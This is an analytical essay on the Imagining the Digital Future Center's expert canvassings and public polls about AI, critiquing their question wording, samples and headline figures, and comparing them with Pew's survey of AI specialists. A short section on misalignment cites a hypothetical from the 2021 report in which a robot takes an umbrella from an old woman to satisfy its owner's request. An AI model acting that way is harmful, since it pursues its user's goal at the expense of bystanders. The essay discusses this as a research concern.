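In a 2020 report, 49% of respondents expected technology to mostly weaken democracy by 2030, and 33% expected it to mostly strengthen democracy. In a 2022 report, 54% expected an immersive "metaverse" to be part of daily life for at least half a billion people by 2040.

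In the June 2023 report on the best and worst changes in digital life by 2035, respondents could choose a middle answer. Of the 305 respondents, 42% were equally excited and concerned, 37% were more concerned than excited, and 18% were more excited than concerned. This suggests that some of the apparent disagreement in the yes-or-no rounds came from forcing people with mixed views to pick a side.

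For the 2024 study, which the center published alongside a poll of the American public, Rainie and Anderson asked what people stood to gain and lose from AI by 2040. Many respondents argued in their essays that societies would have to rebuild established institutions and that people would have to reconsider what it means to be human. The center returned to the second theme in *Being Human in 2035* (2025), for which respondents rated AI's likely effect on twelve human traits. For nine of these, including empathy, mental well-being and the capacity for deep thinking, more people expected harm than benefit. The exceptions were curiosity and learning, decision-making and problem-solving, and creativity. People could think less deeply and still solve problems better if machines did much of the thinking.

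### Resilience in 2026

In the canvassing of December 2025 to February 2026, Anderson and Rainie first asked experts when AI would play a "significantly larger role" in daily life and key systems. The answer was within ten years for 82% and ten to twenty years for 13%. (The summary mistakenly gives the second period as 20 to 30 years.) Asked how far AI would by then "influence, guide or control" people's activities and decisions, 56% said it would do so in most or nearly all of them. The 56% didn't necessarily expect machines to be in charge, since even a weather app influences whether someone takes a coat.

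Among respondents, 53% expected most people to be very or somewhat resilient in adjusting to AI, and 45% expected them to be only a little resilient or not at all. Anderson and Rainie put the 45% first in their summary, under the label "resilience worries." Respondents were almost evenly divided on whether most people would be satisfied with AI's influence over their lives: 31% expected more satisfaction than dissatisfaction, 32% expected the reverse, and 33% expected equal amounts. The summary instead gives 33% for satisfaction and 31% for dissatisfaction, a small difference that reverses which side is ahead.

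The main recommendation was to reform institutions before asking individuals to adapt. Fernando Barrio, a law professor in Britain, argued that AI moves uncertainty from visible human disagreements into opaque technical systems, where it is hard to tell who is responsible. Personal toughness is of little use to someone who doesn't know who made a decision or how to challenge it. Rotenberg concluded that people can't be expected to find errors in complex systems by themselves, and need courts, regulators and ombudspersons who treat automated decisions as a possible source of injustice. Other proposals included independent safety audits before release, international "red lines," and areas of work closed to AI.

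Some respondents wanted AI to be less convenient. Evelyne Tauchnitz, an ethicist at the University of Lucerne, wrote that "some friction is protective," and Helen Edwards of the Artificiality Institute suggested letting students struggle with a problem before offering them AI help.

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, was much more confident in people's existing ability to cope, and predicted that the AI transition would be "our finest moment." People have adapted to many disruptive technologies, which partly supports his view, but much of that adaptation came through new institutions such as labor laws and public schools. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman objected to talk of an imperative to adapt. According to the heading of her essay, it implies that AI is inevitable, when its development should be open to political and democratic decisions.

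Suchman's objection applies to the essay prompt too. Anderson and Rainie asked those who expected a much larger role for AI what actions "we" must take "right now to reinforce human and systems resilience." This wording invites proposals for action, and the word "systems" points toward institutions. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* says the "vast majority" of respondents called for a coordinated "resilience infrastructure." But no multiple-choice question covered this, and only 251 of the 386 respondents answered the essay prompt. Even if all 251 had called for it, they would have been 65% of the total. The 82% measures only how soon respondents expect AI's role to grow.

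### Why 63%, 32% and 44% are not a trend

The hopeful share halved between 2018 and 2020 and partly recovered by 2022, but the questions were different each time, so the shares alone don't show whether optimism changed. Someone could have answered yes, then no, then no without changing their mind, if they expected AI to make most people better off, companies to run it mainly for profit, and users to have little control over it.

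The respondents also changed from round to round, and the middle round took place during the first summer of the pandemic. To measure a change in opinion, the researchers would have had to ask the same question each time, either of the same people or of comparable random samples.

### What keeps coming up

The written answers are more consistent across rounds than the votes. Loss of agency came first among the five concerns of 2018, was the whole subject of the February 2023 report, and was respondents' greatest worry in 2026. Respondents raised concentrated power in every round, from Surman's monopolies to the 2026 fear of "techno-feudalism," in which the owners of capital and data centers would take all the gains from AI. They described dependence as lost skills in 2018, a preference for convenience in 2023, and "automated complacency," or trusting fluent machines too much, in 2026.

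Job losses were a main theme in 2018 and again in 2026, when respondents also worried that people would lose the sense of identity that work gives them. Job losses were not a main theme of the 2021 or February 2023 reports, probably because the questions for those reports were about other topics.

Some of this consistency comes from how the researchers worded their questions. The 2018 question contained the words "autonomy and agency," so it isn't surprising that respondents wrote about them. The 2026 essay prompt didn't mention agency, but respondents had just answered a question about how far AI would "control" their activities. Some people also responded more than once, including Savage, Rotenberg and Templeton. The recurrence shows that these worries persist among participants, but not that a new group independently raised them each time.

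By 2026 respondents were writing much more about AI companions and software agents that act on people's behalf. Judith Donath of Harvard had already predicted in 2018 that by 2030 people would consider a "bot confidant" essential for psychological well-being. Donath also warned that such companions would really serve the companies and politicians who control them.

### AI with goals of its own

When respondents write about losing control, they usually mean losing it to a company or a government, or giving it up for convenience. AI safety researchers also worry about misalignment, meaning an AI system pursuing a goal its makers or users did not intend. Misalignment is not among the main worries listed in the 2018, 2021, February 2023 or 2026 reports. In 2018, Anderson and colleagues noted only that "a few" respondents worried about the wholesale destruction of humanity, and even the "mayhem"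 category mostly covered people misusing AI.

A few respondents directly raised the possibility that AI would not be aligned with human interests. In 2018 Alexey Turchin, who studies risks to humanity's survival, warned of "non-aligned human-level AI" before 2030. Marc Brenman, a consultant, wrote of machines in general, "There is no inherent necessity that they will care for us."

Michael Dyer, a computer scientist at UCLA, gave the clearest example in the 2021 report. An owner asks a robot for an umbrella, and the robot takes one from an old woman in the street. Nobody has misused the robot, and it has done what its owner asked, but it hasn't considered anyone else's goals. Dyer therefore argued that ethical planning is much harder than ordinary planning. Karger, by contrast, expected AI systems in 2030 to remain "machines that do what their human users tell them to do." That isn't entirely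 reassuring, because a machine can cause harm by following an instruction literally, as Dyer's robot does.

The questions may partly explain why so few respondents discussed misalignment. The researchers asked whether organizations would adopt ethical principles and whether designers would give users control. Both questions are about people's choices rather than whether the systems will behave as planned. The 2026 prompt was broader, but misalignment still didn't become a main theme. Roger Spitz, a respondent in that round, thought the greater danger might be "superstupidity," his term for people relying on systems they don't understand.

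## Surveys of the public, colleges and AI specialists

Since 2024 the center has also published national polls, in which polling firms survey a cross-section of adults. Most respondents know less about AI than the canvassed experts, but their answers, unlike the experts', can represent a defined population.

How well a poll describes the public depends on how the polling firm finds respondents. The research company SSRS recruits its panel at random, mainly from postal addresses, according to Project Liberty Institute and SSRS's *Project Liberty Institute/SSRS Poll*, so its polls use probability samples. The center's poll on AI companions used a non-probability sample. According to Rainie and Husser's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the polling firm YouGov interviewed members of online panels, matched them to census data on gender, age, race and education, and weighted the results. Matching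 can correct for a shortage of older people, for example, but neither matching nor the margin of error accounts for the possibility that people who join online panels are keener on chatbots than people who don't.

| Fieldwork | Subject | Firm and sample | Size | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 21–23, 2025 | LLM use | SSRS, probability | 939 adults, including 500 LLM users | ±3.2 for adults, ±5.1 for users |
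| July 17–20, 2025 | Human traits by 2035 | SSRS, probability | 1,005 adults | ±3.5 |
| May 14–18, 2026 | Purpose, human bonds and LLM use | Probably SSRS, probability | 1,505 adults, including 1,163 LLM users | At least ±2.5 for adults (calculated) |
| May 18–22, 2026 | AI companions | YouGov, not probability | 4,268 adult internet users, including 1,000 companion users | ±3.7 for companion users |

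The "probably" in the third row marks an inference. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, call their sample nationally representative. SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) covers the same five days and gives the same figure for weekly AI use, so the two surveys probably share respondents. The margin of ±2.5 is for a simple random sample of 1,505. The real margin is larger because the researchers interviewed extra people from some groups and then weighted the answers.

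### The polls of 2024 and 2025

In February 2024 the center published a public poll and an expert study on AI's effects by 2040. Another poll that year covered AI and the presidential election. About three in four Americans feared that someone would abuse AI in the campaign, according to news headlines collected by the Imagining the Digital Future Center. It is still hard to say whether they were right to worry, because a fake video can reach millions of people without changing how they vote.

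In the January 2025 survey about LLMs, reported in *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025), 52% of adults said they used them. Most of the other results describe only these users, of whom 51% used LLMs mainly for informal learning, 24% mainly for work and 9% mainly for social purposes such as casual conversation. While 54% said LLMs had made them more productive, 50% had felt lazy using them and 23% had made a significant mistake or bad decision by relying on wrong information.

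The same survey included a question closely related to misalignment, a topic the canvassed experts seldom raised. Asked about the next decade, 40% of users thought it very or somewhat likely that LLMs would "develop their own identity and goals," and 55% thought it likely that LLMs would remain under human control and responsive to human needs. SSRS put these two questions to different halves of the sample, each with a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is unknown how many users would have thought both outcomes likely.

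In July 2025 the center asked the public the same questions about twelve human traits that it had asked experts six months earlier. The experts had expected more harm than benefit for nine of the traits, while the public expected it for all twelve, according to SSRS. The public was much more pessimistic about curiosity, creativity and decision-making, and more likely to answer "don't know," Elon University reported. The identical wording makes this a better comparison than most, but the public survey used a random sample of adults, while the experts chose to take part. Experts who have spent their careers on digital technology may be more hopeful about it because of what they know, or they may have chosen those careers because they were hopeful.

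### Did LLM use rise from 52% to 65%?

Rainie and Anderson report that in May 2026, 65% of adults had used an LLM in the past week, "up from 52% in early 2025." Both figures are shares of all adults, but the 2025 figure covers any use, not just use in the past week, because the question began "Do you ever use." According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center, the 52% who said yes included 27% of adults who used LLMs several times a week or more and 25% who used them less often.

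Someone who opened ChatGPT once a month would count as a user in 2025 but usually not in 2026. So if people answered accurately, the share who had used an LLM in any given week of early 2025 was between 27% and 52%, and the true rise was more than 13 points.

Other surveys from 2026 found less use. In March, Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 adults which AI services they had used in the past week, and 49% said none. In February, about half of adults told Pew Research Center that they "ever" used chatbots (*About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, 2026). Use may have jumped in the spring. PPC Land reported that use of Google's Gemini in SSRS's tracking poll rose from 25% of adults in February to 38% in May. But a 13-point gain in three months is very fast, and some of it could come from people who saw Gemini's answers in other Google products and counted that as use. It is safe to say that at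 least half of American adults now use LLMs, and that more use them regularly than in early 2025. The 65% figure needs confirmation from another firm.

The change in wording may affect other comparisons too. The share of users who thought LLMs were smarter than themselves rose from 49% to 56%. But if "users" in 2026 meant people who had used an LLM in the past week, the 2026 group excluded many occasional users of the kind included in the earlier group.

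### Purpose, human bonds and the benefits of use

The two best-known results of *Human Purpose in Peril* cover all adults. In the first, 69% said AI would weaken bonds between people, including 33% who said "a lot." In the second, respondents had to choose between two statements: 64% chose the statement that AI replaces people "in most tasks" and undermines their sense of purpose and meaning, while 36% chose the statement that it frees people from "most routine tasks" and lets them find greater purpose.

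This forced choice has the same weakness as several of the canvassing questions. The two statements differ both in how much work AI takes over and in what results, and neither suits someone who expects little change. Responses were milder on a question that left more room for mixed views, about whether people would keep their sense of motivation and purpose. On that question, 46% were not confident and 15% were, which leaves 39% somewhere in between. Most Americans seem to lean toward worry, but the 64% figure probably overstates how many have a settled view.

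The Imagining the Digital Future Center overstates the result further in its online summary, saying that "nearly two-thirds" of adults expect AI to seriously diminish people's "sense of purpose, agency and thinking." The statement that 64% chose was only about purpose and meaning. Fifty-five percent were not confident that people would keep their ability to think critically.

The figures on benefits cover only adults who use LLMs. Of these users, 52% said AI had improved their motivation to learn new skills, and 5% said it had worsened it. For written communication the figures were 49% and 6%, for creativity 45% and 8%, and for critical thinking 42% and 8%. Sanchez (2026) reported in *Survey* that 49% said LLMs had played a role in managing a medical condition, and that 88% said they learned something new from AI at least some of the time. Of the same users, 51% felt at least sometimes that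 they were being lazy, and 39% that they were growing too dependent on LLMs for answers.

People may be more worried about others than about themselves. Only 8% of users said AI had worsened their own critical thinking, while 55% of adults lacked confidence in other people's critical thinking. Self-reports are weak evidence because someone who has stopped thinking carefully may not notice. Testing people's reasoning before and after months of LLM use would provide better evidence than either survey question.

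### AI companions

Elon University (2026) announced in September that 27% of American adults who use the internet have "significant emotional or social interactions" with LLMs. One heading in the report gives the figure as "27% of U.S. adults," but it applies only to internet users.

"Significant" is too strong, because a person counted as a companion user if they had used an LLM in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including to amuse or entertain themselves. Someone who once asked ChatGPT for a funny poem would qualify. Newsday wrote that the respondents "regularly" used AI for emotional and social queries, but 8% of them used chatbots only a few times a year for any purpose.

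Among the 1,000 companion users, 66% had used AI for entertainment, 38% for personal advice, 32% to discuss their feelings, 20% when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. Companion users are 27% of adult internet users, so about 5% of adult internet users (0.27 × 20%) had used AI when lonely and about 2% for romantic chat, which is still millions of people.

The share of people who see AI as a friend depends on how the question is asked. Asked directly, 31% of companion users said they considered it a friend, and 15% said it was more complicated than that. When Rainie and Husser offered a choice of descriptions, 45% chose "just a tool," 38% said it was mostly a tool with some friendly conversations, and 17% called it somewhat like a friend or confidante.

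According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 77% of companion users often or sometimes feel better after using AI and 65% feel comforted, while 16% feel worse. Thirty-five percent said their chatbot at times agrees with them too much, and 15% said it at times makes them feel less in touch with reality. Thirty-nine percent had told AI things they would not tell other people, though only 31% of companion users had a lot of trust or complete trust that their chats were private. Most would rather talk to friends and family (59%) than to AI (11%), and 27% valued both about equally.

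### Work

The October 2026 results on work are the most pessimistic. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 83% of all adults think AI will destroy more jobs than it adds, 68% think most jobs won't pay enough to live on decently, and 62% think most of the available work will be boring and unrewarding. Among people who had used an LLM in the past week, 80% also expect a net loss of jobs.

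The canvassed experts split 48% to 52% on a similar question in 2014. They were making predictions about 2025, long before ChatGPT, so the contrast is weak evidence of whether experts and the public disagree today. The 83% figure is also not evidence of actual job losses.

The survey also found that 65% of adults think people will lose purpose and dignity if AI takes some of the meaning out of their work. The finding is conditional, so the 65% may include people who don't expect this to happen, such as those who think AI will make work more interesting.

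Workers are more willing to use AI than these forecasts suggest. Sixty-six percent are comfortable using it at work or would welcome it with more training. Half are very or extremely confident that they can adapt their skills for their current job, but only 40% are that confident that they can control their career path. They have little faith in outside help, and only 11% are highly confident that government agencies would be useful if AI significantly affected their jobs.

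Some Americans also hold two views that politicians often treat as opposites. Sixty percent of adults say workers must adapt without expecting outside help, and 59% say people should share the wealth from AI widely, so at least 19% must hold both views.

### Colleges

The center has also worked with universities, mostly through the American Association of Colleges and Universities (AAC&U). In 2023 it coordinated a statement of six principles for AI in higher education. More than 140 organizations, administrators, researchers and faculty members from 47 countries helped write the statement, and the center released it that October at the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto. A free student guide to AI, published with AAC&U and the test-preparation company The Princeton Review, reached its third edition in May 2026.

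The center and AAC&U also surveyed 337 university presidents, provosts, deans and other leaders for a January 2025 report, and 1,057 faculty members for a January 2026 report. Large majorities of the faculty warned that AI would make students too reliant on it, weaken their critical thinking, shorten their attention spans and erode academic integrity. The center calls both surveys "national," but this describes only where respondents work. Unless the researchers drew names at random from a list of all leaders or faculty, the samples are opt-in, like those of the canvassings.

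### Pew's survey of AI specialists

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, is based partly on a survey of people whose knowledge of AI is easier to confirm than that of the canvassed experts. Pew's researchers listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024, then surveyed 1,013 of them who lived in the United States and confirmed that their work or research involved AI. They also asked 5,410 adults from Pew's randomly recruited panel many of the same questions.

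The specialists were much more optimistic about AI than the public. Among specialists, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. Similarly, 73% of specialists and 23% of the public expected a positive effect on how people do their jobs. The gap was smaller on the number of jobs, which 39% of specialists and 64% of the public expected to fall. More than half of each group worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI.

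Pew found that people who work on AI and publish about it are much more hopeful than other Americans. It could compare the two groups because it started from a defined list and asked both the same questions at about the same time. An opt-in canvassing, with its changing mix of respondents, doesn't allow this comparison.

Pew's specialists are still not a random sample of everyone who works on AI. The list leaves out engineers who never present at conferences, and some people on it didn't reply. Among the specialists, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, so a list with more women would probably have produced a lower overall percentage.

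Knowing how to build an AI system also doesn't make someone good at predicting wages or elections, and people who have built a career on AI have reasons to think well of it. The public may be too pessimistic because it has heard more about AI's dangers than its uses. Pew measured the gap between the two groups in 2024, but only employment figures from the next two decades can show which group's forecast of the number of jobs was closer.
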